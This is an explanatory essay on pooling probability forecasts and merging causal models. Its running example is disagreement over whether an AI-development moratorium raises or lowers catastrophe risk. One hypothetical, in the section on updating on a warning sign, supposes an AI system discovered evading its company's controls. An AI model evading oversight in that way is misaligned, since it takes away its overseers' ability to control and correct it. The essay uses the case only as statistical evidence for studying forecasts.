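# When averaging incompatible world models destroys information about AI risk

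## What it means to average two models or to extend one

A world model is a person's causal account of how the world works. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) might lead to a catastrophe rest on such accounts, and careful people hold accounts that cannot both be right. Someone who takes advice from two of these people can handle the disagreement in three ways. They can average, replacing the two probabilities with one in between. They can extend, building a larger model that accommodates both accounts. Or they can keep the accounts apart and report each. This choice predates the worry about AI. Keith (1996) put it to climate researchers in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*

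### Probabilities and causal models

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. If the event has never happened, the number cannot be a frequency. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of slides on interviewing experts, Morgan treats such a number as one person's belief, informed by all the evidence that person has. Such beliefs must still obey the laws of probability. Numbers are also less ambiguous than words. When members of a committee that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency put figures on the word "likely", the lowest probability they associated with it varied across four orders of magnitude.

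Two people can arrive at 10% through different reasoning, though, and a forecaster can't tell from the figure alone what would happen if somebody acted. Predicting that requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that specify which variable depends on which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and how far someone has turned the knob. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone has pressed it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob at 3, the highest setting, the meat comes out well done.

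An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. To work out the result, we replace the equation for that variable with the chosen value and leave the other equations alone. Suppose a cook forces the flame to 1, whatever the knob's position. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame affects only the things that depend on it. Someone who merely sees a low flame, by contrast, has evidence about the knob's position. Similarly, governments might adopt a moratorium on AI because something alarming has already happened, so news of a moratorium could be a reason to raise one's estimate of the danger, even if imposing a moratorium reduces the danger.

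In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) consider a policymaker who wants to reduce violence in prisons, or deaths from famine, and has a team of experts to consult. They argue that she needs "more than probabilities" to choose an action. She also needs each expert's causal model, and these models may conflict even over variables they share. For example, one expert may think two factors are unconnected while another thinks one causes the other.

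### Doubt about parameters and doubt about structure

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of the quantities in a model whose form is settled, such as how much heat the grill gives off at a particular setting. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which causes and equations belong in the model. *Structural uncertainty through the lens of model building* (Baldissera Pacchetti, 2020) defines it for climate modelling as uncertainty about whether a model's mathematical structure accurately represents its target. Statisticians routinely allow for parameter uncertainty, but according to *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995), they allow for structural uncertainty much less often. They commonly search the data for the best-looking structure and then treat it as known to be correct, which tends to produce error bands that are too narrow.

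In a calculation of an asteroid's path, the asteroid's position, velocity and mass are parameters, while whether the calculation can leave out the other planets is a question of structure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use this example in *Probing the Improbable*. They think dividing errors into only parameters and structure is too crude for catastrophic risks, because the background theory may also be wrong or someone may make an arithmetic mistake.

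Doubt about a model's structure matters most when a forecast extends beyond the data. Draper's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after take-off in January 1986. Engineers had records of erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets from 23 earlier flights, none of them launched below 53°F. The temperature forecast for the Challenger launch was 31°F. Draper fitted six models to the records, one of which left out temperature. The other five gave almost the same estimates at the temperatures already flown, but at 31°F their mean estimates of the probability of erosion ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. A forecast of an AI catastrophe extends even further beyond the data, because there are no past cases to fit.

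### The moratorium example

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a summary reproduced in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), the bill would pause all AI development in the United States. Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, allowed that a temporary pause might be necessary but thought the bill went too far. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports a sharper objection from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that a halt could increase the risk of an AI takeover. People in this argument disagree about whether a pause would raise or lower the risk, and by how much.

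An invented example, much simpler than the real dispute, isolates that feature.

In Model A, the danger comes from the leading AI companies, which are racing towards systems they do not yet know how to control. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if the race continues. A moratorium lowers it to 10% because it stops these companies and gives researchers time to work out methods of control, while developers beyond its reach are too far behind to add much risk.

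In Model B, the leading companies already know well enough how to build AI safely, and the risk is only 2% as long as they stay ahead. The danger comes from less careful developers close behind them, whom the moratorium would not cover. It would hold back the careful companies and let the less careful ones overtake them, raising the risk to 22%.

| | Risk without moratorium | Risk with moratorium | Effect of moratorium |
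| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 30% | 10% | 20 points lower |
| Model B | 2% | 22% | 20 points higher |
| Equal-weight average | 16% | 16% | none |

The two models are incompatible in the relevant sense because they differ on how catastrophe, a variable they share, depends on one of its causes. They cannot both be right as they stand.

The figures are made up, but both stories resemble published views. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause as soon as possible to gain time, on the view that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence is more than a year or two away. It responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and quotes his view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and that building AI safely is possible. *On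 restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Restraint leads to safety progress in Model A, but in Model B it holds back the wrong people.

### Three responses

The simplest response is to average the outputs. With half the weight on each model, the risk is 16% both with and without the moratorium. A reader who sees only the bottom row of the table would conclude that the moratorium has no effect, which nobody consulted believes. Morgan warns that when experts rely on very different underlying models, the combined distribution may not adequately represent anyone's judgment.

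The effect averages to exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen. With 60% of the weight on Model A and 40% on Model B, the average falls from 18.8% without the moratorium to 14.8% with it. That 4-point effect is a fifth the size of the effect under either model, and it would make the moratorium look like a mildly helpful policy on which people broadly agree.

A second response is to build a larger model that includes the underlying disagreement between A and B as a variable: whether the main source of danger lies within the moratorium's reach. If it does, the moratorium lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, and if it doesn't, the moratorium raises the risk from 2% to 22%. Statisticians call this model expansion, with A and B as special cases of the larger model.

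With a 50% chance on each value of the new variable, the larger model still returns 16% and 16%. But the extension has turned the disagreement into a crux, a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view of the main question, and people can look for evidence on it. The larger model can also represent actions that neither original model could, such as an agreement that brings the outside developers under the moratorium. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a policy of this type, in which a company pauses on its own and resumes training if its pause does not cause others to pause. Assessing this policy requires a model with a variable for how others respond.

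Extending the models requires new numbers. "Source of danger" combines two questions, whether the leading companies can control what they build and whether capable outsiders will press on regardless. Answering them separately gives four combinations. Model A covers the one where the companies lack control and the outsiders do not matter, and Model B covers the one where the companies have control and the outsiders press on. Nobody has supplied numbers for the other two, though Lifland's position falls in one of them. Lifland holds that many years of slowdown are necessary and that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so Lifland wants an international deal. Alrajeh and colleagues set formal conditions for whether two models fit together at all.

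The remaining response is only to report both models. When Draper presented the case for weighting models to the Royal Statistical Society, the statistician David Cox resisted it. Cox's 1988 report on the spread of AIDS in England and Wales had shown the results of 11 models side by side, with two pages on their merits and limitations. Cox said that putting probabilities on them might have introduced "an air of bogus quantification". Peter Donnelly, in the same discussion, thought it undesirable to list the conclusions of different models without commenting on how plausible each one is or how well it fits the data. Cox's report did comment on its models in words, so the two differ over whether the comment should be a number. In the moratorium example, a reader given a bare list of A and B could not tell whether Model B is a serious alternative or a fringe one.

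### Where the loss occurs

A report can average two models and still show both. A mixture combines several models' distributions, each with a weight, and keeps the parts on record. The table above is a small mixture once the equal weights are added. Anyone who has it can compute the 16%, but nobody can recover the table from the 16% alone, because two forecasters who agreed that the risk is 16% and that a moratorium changes nothing would produce the same pair of numbers. Averaging therefore loses information only when someone keeps the final figure and discards the rest. Draper asks, as a minimum, that readers be able to see each model's prediction and its probability, so that they can judge whether the composite is sensible.

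Oil price forecasts from 1980 show how focusing on one scenario can hide the range of possible outcomes. That year, a working group of 43 economists and energy experts, assembled at Stanford University, ran 10 economic models under 12 scenarios. Their final report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Averaged across the models, that scenario implied a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range from $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested some $500 billion based on forecasts like these. One of the 11 neglected scenarios was similar to what happened. Averaging over models was not the main cause of the error, and keeping every scenario would not have produced a good central forecast either. Draper's fuller mixture had a mean of about $46 and put $13 just below its first percentile. But it showed a much wider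 range of outcomes, and Draper argues that decision makers who saw it would have hedged more.

A forecaster may still have good reasons to want the single number. Some decisions depend on how likely a catastrophe is and hardly at all on its cause; someone deciding how much food to stockpile can use the 16% as it stands. Averaging also guards against false confidence in one argument. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. This calculation is a weighted average of two cases, and leaving it out would be a mistake. Combining forecasts also tends to improve them. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews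 more than fifty years of research and concludes that combined forecasts are, on average, substantially better than the forecasts that go into them. And sometimes a calculation has room for only one input. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on forecasting patients' survival, makes this point about cost-effectiveness models, where carrying every expert's view through every variant would give the decision maker too many scenarios. Morgan disagrees in part, and would never combine experts' distributions for use in a larger non-linear model.

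We therefore need evidence about when a single number keeps everything its user needs, and when averaging cancels a difference between models that the decision depends on. Testing accuracy answers only part of this. A forecasting contest can show that an average came closer to what happened than its components did. But if a government imposes the moratorium, nobody will observe the world without it, so even a forecast of catastrophe that scores well can't show whether the forecaster was right about the moratorium's effect.

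## What the mathematics of pooling keeps and loses

Pooling is any rule that turns several probabilities for one event into one. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) write that it is better to combine the information behind the forecasts and make a single forecast from all of it. They acknowledge that this is rarely possible, since companies keep data confidential and experts often can't identify the background knowledge behind their intuitions. The forecasts alone therefore contain less information than the forecasters had, and their average contains even less. The information lost in averaging depends partly on the kind of average used.

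### The linear and logarithmic pools

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean. If n people give an event E the probabilities P₁(E) to Pₙ(E), the pooled probability is

P(E) = w₁P₁(E) + w₂P₂(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

The logarithmic pool multiplies where the linear pool adds. It starts from possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things could turn out, and gives each world ω the probability

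P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × P₂(ω)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

where c is whatever constant makes the worlds' probabilities add up to 1. If there are only two worlds, catastrophe and no catastrophe, dividing one probability by the other cancels the constant and leaves the weighted geometric mean of the odds. (The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p).) This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

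In the moratorium example, the equal-weight linear pool gives a 16% risk both with and without a moratorium. Without a moratorium, the odds are 0.429 under Model A (a 30% risk) and 0.0204 under Model B (2%). Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.0935, which corresponds to a probability of 8.6%. With a moratorium, the risks are 10% and 22%, and the same calculation gives 15.0%.

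From the same four numbers and the same weights, one average implies that the moratorium has no effect on the risk, and the other, the geometric mean, implies that it raises the risk by about three quarters. The geometric mean works with ratios of odds, and the moratorium multiplies B's odds by about 14 but divides A's by only about 4, so B's view of the policy outweighs A's.

### Marginal probabilities

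Pooling rules are easier to compare by the properties they preserve. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, start with two. The first is that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the probabilities its members gave to that event. The second, unanimity, is that if everyone holds the same opinions, the group should hold them too. Aczél and Wagner, and separately McConway, proved in the early 1980s that when there are more than two possible worlds, only linear pools have both properties.

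McConway also proved that the first property is equivalent to marginalisation. A pooling rule satisfies marginalisation if people get the same answer whether they add up their detailed probabilities before or after pooling. For example, if several forecasters divide catastrophe into a few types and use a linear pool, the pooled probabilities of the types always add up to the pooled probability of catastrophe.

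The geometric mean of odds does not guarantee this. In an example from the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event about 32.5%, which adds up to only about 97%. Applying the full logarithmic pool to all three events gives each a third, so the total is 100% again. But then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two separately. The post's author objects in the comments that a forecast shouldn't rise predictably because someone asked additional questions.

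### Consistency under new evidence

The main theoretical attraction of the logarithmic pool is that it is externally Bayesian. When everyone agrees how strongly new evidence supports each possible world, updating each person's probabilities and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Dietrich and List point out that without this property, someone could influence the group's conclusion by choosing when to disclose a piece of information.

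Suppose everyone considers some evidence three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Updating on it multiplies everyone's odds by three. Without a moratorium, A's probability rises from 30% to 56.3% and B's from 2% to 5.8%, and the arithmetic mean of the updated probabilities is 31.0%. Averaging first gives 16%, which updates to 36.4%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 21.9% in either order.

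The linear pool fails the test only if the weights stay fixed after evidence that is more probable under one model than the other. Here the evidence was more probable under A than under B, by a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.04, so it should shift weight towards A. Moving the weights from 50/50 to about 61/39 brings the average of the updated figures to 36.4%, the same figure that pooling first gives.

Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian pool. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, by Genest, McConway and Schervish, later described every pool with this property. Dietrich and List explain that these include versions whose weights depend on the opinions themselves. In *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, Allard, Comunian and Renard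 (2012) credit a similar uniqueness result for yes-or-no events to Genest and Zidek's 1986 survey, *Combining Probability Distributions*.

No pooling rule has every attractive property. A linear pool with fixed weights is externally Bayesian only if it puts all the weight on one person, so requiring both marginalisation and external Bayesianity means disregarding every opinion but one. Genest described this kind of outcome, when it follows from two intuitively appealing axioms, as generally unacceptable.

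Even when every expert considers two events independent, the events may be dependent under the pooled probabilities. Genest and Wagner (1987), in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, showed that with at least five possible worlds, a large class of reasonable-looking pooling rules can always preserve independence only by adopting a single expert's probabilities. They concluded that decision makers should stop requiring rules to preserve independence. Genest and Zidek, and later Allard and colleagues, agreed.

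| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps unanimous opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Marginalisation | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity | No, with fixed weights | Yes |
| Keeps agreed independence | No | Not in general |

### Updating on a warning sign

External Bayesianity only covers evidence whose force everyone agrees on. Dietrich and List explicitly allow people to start from different probabilities, but require them to agree on what the new information supports. Incompatible models often differ on what the same information supports.

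Suppose a leading AI company discovers one of its systems evading the company's controls. The probability of this is 0.8 under Model A, in which nobody yet knows how to control such systems, and 0.1 under Model B, in which the leading companies do know how. Suppose also that each model's estimate of the risk already allows for events like this, so the discovery changes how likely each model is to be right but not the estimate within either model.

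With equal weights beforehand, the overall probability of the warning sign is 0.45, of which 0.40 comes from A. By Bayes' rule, A's weight after the discovery is 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. The risk without a moratorium becomes 0.89 × 30% + 0.11 × 2%, or about 27%. With a moratorium, it is about 11%. The moratorium, which appeared to have no effect before the discovery, now appears to cut the risk by more than 15 percentage points. If people look for the sign and don't find it, A's weight falls instead, and the risk is about 7% without a moratorium and 20% with one.

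Someone who kept only the original 16% can't compute any of this. They would also need the probability of the warning sign if a catastrophe is coming (about 0.76) and if it isn't (about 0.39), which come from the two models and their weights. Two forecasters who agreed on 16% might have no reason to change their estimate after seeing the sign.

The logarithmic pool does no better here, despite its consistency. When it is applied to every combination of warning sign or no sign and catastrophe or no catastrophe, the pooled risk without a moratorium is 8.6% both before and after the discovery. The linear pool of the same possibilities rises from 16% to 27%, because it is a mixture and evidence can shift weight between its parts. So a linear pool can respond correctly to this sign if somebody pooled the joint probabilities of the sign and the catastrophe and kept the result. For a sign nobody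 thought of in advance, they would have to go back to the models.

### Multiplying averaged steps

A second loss occurs when a forecast depends on several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. One model gives each step a probability of 0.9, the other gives each 0.1, and in both models the steps are independent. The probability that both steps happen is 0.81 under the first model and 0.01 under the second, which averages to 0.41 with equal weights. If a forecaster averages each step first, each gets a probability of 0.5, and their product is 0.25.

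Multiplying the averages is wrong because the steps are no longer independent once we are unsure which model is right. Seeing the first step happen is evidence for the first model and raises the probability of the second step from 0.50 to 0.82. The error grows with the number of steps. With five steps, the mixture gives about 30% and the product of the averages gives about 3%.

Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. If one model gives the two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the joint probability is 0.09 under both. The averages are still 0.5 each, so their product is still 0.25, almost three times the probability that both models give. Nobody can tell from the averages alone whether multiplying them will understate the risk or overstate it.

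When one model gives both steps 0.9 and the other gives both 0.1, the logarithmic pool puts the joint probability at 0.25. Genest and Wagner's result doesn't apply because there are only four possible worlds, and the pool keeps the two steps independent, as they are in both models. But if one of the two models is correct and each is equally likely to be, the joint probability should be 0.41, so preserving independence is a mistake. Dietrich and List suggest that a pool should preserve independence only where it reflects the structure of causal connections. Even this needs care, because the steps in this example have no causal connection in either model, but their probabilities both depend on which model is right.

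Pooling the steps before the conclusion can still make sense. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops a "premise-based" approach, which first pools the probabilities of basic events and then uses these to constrain the probabilities of events derived from them. If two steps each have a pooled probability of 0.5, the probability that both hold can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. To get 0.25, we must also assume that the steps are independent.

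### How much information the average drops

We can quantify the disagreement between models using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has none. Without a moratorium, a 30% risk has an entropy of 0.88 bits and a 2% risk has 0.14, for an average of 0.51. The pooled risk of 16% has an entropy of 0.63. The difference, about 0.12 bits, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' forecasts.

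This number is how much, on average, learning which model is right would reduce our uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen. It is also how much, on average, learning whether a catastrophe happened would reduce our uncertainty about which model was right. Settling a question with two equally likely answers takes 1 bit, so 0.12 bits is small, and even if we could wait for the outcome, it would usually leave the dispute open. The same calculation for the warning sign, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, gives about 0.40 bits. Looking for the sign would therefore tell us more than three times as much about the models as waiting for the outcome, and we could learn it without a catastrophe happening.

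A disagreement can be harmful even when the divergence is small. With a moratorium, the two forecasts are 10% and 22%, and their divergence is only 0.02 bits, but the models differ by 40 percentage points on how the moratorium changes the risk. The divergence misses this difference because it compares only the forecasts of one outcome. The value of settling the disagreement depends on which action is best under each model and what is at stake.

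The law of total variance divides up the uncertainty in a different way:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between the models' means

If a catastrophe counts as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pooled probability of catastrophe. That probability is 16% with or without a moratorium, so the total variance is 0.1344 in both cases. Without a moratorium, 0.1148 of this lies within the models and 0.0196 between them. With a moratorium, only 0.0036 lies between them. The pooled probability alone therefore can't show how the variance is split.

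The split matters for deciding what to study, because only evidence about which model is right can reduce the variance between them. All the variance in the moratorium's effect is between models. Each model predicts a definite effect, either 20 points down or 20 points up, so the mean effect is zero with a standard deviation of 20 points. Running Model A in more detail to refine its 30% would barely change that difference.

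### Calibration and extremising

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. A weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts, called a linear pool, is miscalibrated. Hora proved this for probability densities in 2004, and Ranjan and Gneiting showed it for probabilities in 2010. Gneiting and Ranjan later traced the problem to the spread of the pooled distribution, which linear pooling tends to increase.

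For example, an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each see a separate, independent clue that moves them to either 80% or 20%. Both are calibrated. When both say 80%, each clue has multiplied the odds by four, so the correct odds are 16 to 1 and the event happens 94% of the time. The linear pool gives only 80% because it averages the two pieces of evidence instead of adding them together.

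*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that for calibrated forecasts, this underconfidence is twice their expected disagreement. We can check this in the example with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The pool's own probabilities imply an average score of 0.189, but its actual average is 0.131. The gap of 0.058 is twice the expected disagreement of 0.029, measured as the variance between the two forecasts. The paper also shows that averaging quantiles, such as the forecasters' medians and 90th percentiles, gives a narrower distribution than the linear pool but doesn't restore calibration either.

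Extremising corrects for this underconfidence. It pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. When both forecasters say 80%, the pooled odds are 4 to 1, and squaring them gives the correct 16 to 1. If both had seen the same clue, the right power would have been 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

The right direction to adjust a pooled forecast also depends on the experts' starting probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts with independent evidence who both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, their combined evidence implies a probability of 10%. If they started from 10%, it implies 50%, and pushing the 25% further towards zero would make the forecast worse.

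Dietrich and List recommend multiplying people's probabilities when each person has private information on top of a shared background, with an adjustment so that the shared background counts only once. They prove that only rules of this multiplicative type give the same result whether one person learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. The argument for multiplying fails if the private information is correlated, because some of the evidence then counts twice.

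Contradictory models of AI risk fit that assumption poorly. The people behind Models A and B may have drawn different conclusions from reading the same papers and watching the same companies. Squaring the geometric mean of their odds gives a 0.9% risk without a moratorium, lower than either of them believes. That would be reasonable if each had independent evidence for safety that the other lacked. But if one of the models is right, the risk is 30% or 2%, and nothing in the disagreement supports a figure below both.

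Real disputes may combine the two situations. Someone who holds Model A might know more about the leading companies' control methods, while someone who holds Model B might know more about the developers just behind them. Their evidence is complementary, but it concerns different parts of the problem. Raising the pooled odds to a single power can't apply each piece of evidence to the part it concerns, so they would do better to tell each other what they know.

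The failure of calibration also matters less for contradictory models, because the theorem assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. If two people have the same information and give 30% and 2%, they can't both have drawn the right probability from it. Gneiting and Ranjan note that the linear pool's extra spread helps explain why it succeeds when the individual forecasts are overconfident. But according to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, although the pool tends towards underconfidence as the forecasters become more diverse, it can remain overconfident if they are overconfident themselves.

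A forecaster with a long record can estimate the correction. Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed linear pool passes the linear pool through a curve with two parameters, α and β. Setting both to 1 returns the ordinary linear pool, and other values can sharpen or widen the forecast. But *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) explains that the parameters and the weights have to be estimated from training data. Weather forecasters have plenty of training data, but none exists for AI catastrophes, so anyone who extremises those forecasts has to base the size of the correction on other kinds of questions.

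### Arithmetic or geometric mean

Some forecasters nevertheless recommend the geometric mean of odds as the default, both because it is externally Bayesian and because of how it treats extreme probabilities. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and it stays about 5% if the lower figure drops to one in a trillion. If the second forecaster has good reason for such confidence, that reason barely affects the result. The same change lowers the geometric mean from about 1% to about one in three million.

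Simulations provide some support for this. Allard and colleagues compared pooling rules on two simulated models common in the earth sciences and found that logarithmic pooling predicted best and linear pooling worst. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who look at the same evolving evidence at different random times. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better. In both cases, the sources hold partial information about a single process.

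The post itself argues for the arithmetic mean. It responds to the point about extreme probabilities by noting that an extreme figure needn't reflect strong evidence. Someone can give a particular sequence of 20 coin flips a probability of about one in a million just by assuming the coin is fair, but would need remarkable knowledge to justify giving it 10%. Log odds also have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable forecaster can move the geometric mean arbitrarily far, while no one can move an arithmetic mean of many probabilities very far. And the expected cost of a catastrophe is proportional to its probability, so a decision maker should care much more about the possibility that the forecaster who said 10% is right than about exactly how small the other forecaster's probability is.

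The post's strongest argument for this case is that the arithmetic mean is correct when one model is right and we don't know which. If Model A is right in 500 of 1,000 situations like the moratorium example, all without a moratorium, and Model B is right in the other 500, a catastrophe follows in 150 of the first group and 10 of the second. The risk is therefore 16%, and the geometric mean, 8.6%, is too low by almost half.

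Allard and colleagues describe the linear pool as a two-stage experiment that first selects a source and then draws the event from that source's probabilities. They consider this a drawback because geologists usually want to combine partial information about one object, such as a rock formation, and their sources aren't competing accounts of it. The two-stage description fits incompatible causal models much better.

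Dietrich and List would resist this conclusion. They think linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair representation of people's opinions, but not epistemically, and they recommend geometric pooling when people share the same information and interpret it differently. The holders of Models A and B fit that description quite well. But the recommendation relies on external Bayesianity, which assumes that people agree about what new evidence would show. The two models disagree about what the warning sign would show, and the geometric pool of their forecasts did not change in response to it.

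Which mean to use therefore depends on what the probabilities represent. The geometric mean is well supported when several people hold partial information about the same question and each has weighed all the considerations, including the chance that their favourite model is wrong. When each probability is conditional on a model that excludes the others, the arithmetic mean gives the right probability of catastrophe for the weights chosen. But that average alone isn't enough to work out what a moratorium would do, or how much to revise the probability when the warning sign appears.

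## When two causal models can be merged into one

Two experts can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both give a region a 50% chance of political conflict next year and a 50% chance of famine, with a 40% chance of both and a 40% chance of neither. Both therefore put the probability of famine at 80% if there is a conflict and 20% if there isn't. If conflict causes famine, as one of them believes, preventing the conflict would cut the risk of famine from 50% to 20%. If famine causes conflict, as the other believes, preventing the conflict would leave the risk of famine at 50%. Pooling their probabilities can't help an aid agency choose between these views, because the probabilities are already identical.

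In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It separates questions about what we can infer from an observation, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. In general, knowing how observations are related is not enough to work out what an action would do.

In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) asked whether pooled probabilities could preserve the causal judgments that all the experts share. In their example, two experts agree that drought and political instability have no causal connection, but disagree about how likely each is. Averaging their probabilities makes the two events correlated, as it did for the two steps to catastrophe. Unlike Genest and Wagner, Bradley and colleagues think a pool should preserve independence when that independence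 rests on shared causal knowledge.

Both positions make sense, but for different purposes. Someone who observes a drought is right to use the correlation, because the drought is evidence about which expert to believe. But neither expert would expect preventing the drought to change instability. A reader who has only the pooled probabilities can't tell that the correlation comes from uncertainty about which expert is right, not from a causal link.

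Averaging can also break an equation that everybody accepts. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the first two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. The averages are €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers, which implies a GDP of €3,090 billion, but the average of the GDP estimates is about €3,016 billion. Medians don't multiply correctly either.

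### Why experts cannot simply vote on causes

Bradley and colleagues therefore combine the causal judgments first and the probabilities afterwards. Each expert draws a graph with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the one directly affects the other. The graph may not contain a cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the start. The authors then look for a rule that turns several graphs into one and meets four conditions:

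- The rule accepts any combination of acyclic graphs.
- The result is always acyclic.
- Whether the result has a particular arrow depends only on which experts drew that arrow, and the rule is neutral between including it and leaving it out.
- No single expert's graph always becomes the group's graph.

With three or more variables, no rule meets all four. Majority voting shows how they clash:

| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
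| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop yields → famine | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Famine → conflict | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conflict → crop yields | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's graph is a cycle even though no expert drew one, because the rule is applied to each arrow separately and a cycle depends on all the arrows together.

Bradley and colleagues don't want to drop the acyclicity condition, which most theorists regard as part of what causation is. Instead, they would sometimes let one trusted expert draw the graph, as long as everyone contributes to the probabilities. They also consider limiting the rule to experts who agree on the order in which events happen, because no vote can then produce a cycle if causes must come before their effects.

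Another option is to require a larger majority. With m variables, the merged model is guaranteed to be acyclic only if each arrow needs support from more than (m − 1)/m of the experts, which is over 75% for four variables and over 90% for ten. With that much support for every arrow, a cycle could appear only if at least one expert had drawn the whole cycle. But few arrows may survive. If all the experts agree that one variable affects another but each proposes a different intermediate step, voting on separate arrows can remove the connection entirely.

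Researchers who learn causal graphs from data have run into the same problem. In *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) average graphs from several algorithms, giving more weight to those that better predict data not used to fit them. They warn that naive averaging can create cycles, and prevent this by keeping only arrows with enough weighted support. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) describes a system that linearly pools the algorithms' support for each causal relation and uses a language model to decide close cases. Both methods need a dataset covering the relevant variables, which nobody has for AI catastrophes.

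Once a group has a graph, Bradley and colleagues pool the probability of each variable given its direct causes. This preserves independence that follows from agreed causes. It also lets the group give more weight to the climatologist on rainfall and to the political scientist on conflict. The method is harder to apply to an expert who rejects the group's graph. If she thinks famine is what leads to conflict, it's unclear what probability she should give for conflict given poor crops.

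A bigger problem is that experts can agree that one variable depends on another but disagree about how, and an arrow in a graph shows only the dependence. In the moratorium example, models A and B both have an arrow from the moratorium to catastrophe, so the vote on the graph is unanimous. But pooling their conditional probabilities with equal weights gives a 16% chance of catastrophe with or without the moratorium. The moratorium therefore has no effect in the pooled model, even though it has one in both A and B.

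### Merging compatible models

Alrajeh and colleagues use the equations in causal models as well as the arrows. Some variables take their values from outside the model, as the weather does in a model of farming, and the equations determine the rest. An intervention prevents an outcome if the outcome would happen without it but not with it, and no smaller part of the intervention would be enough. Preventing an outcome can require more than removing its cause. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it, the rock that arrives first is the cause, but saving the bottle requires stopping both children.

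The central idea is that, for each variable two models share, one model may be able to take the lead. Alrajeh and colleagues call this dominance. In its strict form, a model M dominates a model N on a variable C if it meets three conditions:

1. Starting from C, follow every causal path in M backwards until it reaches a variable that N also contains. The variables reached this way must be exactly the direct causes of C in N. M can have extra steps in between.
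2. Outside influences in M can reach C only through those direct causes.
3. If somebody fixes all the other shared variables, at any values, both models give the same value for C.

Two models are fully compatible if, for each shared variable, one model dominates the other. The dominant model can differ between variables. The merged model takes the equation for each shared variable from the model that dominates on it, and the remaining equations from whichever model has them.

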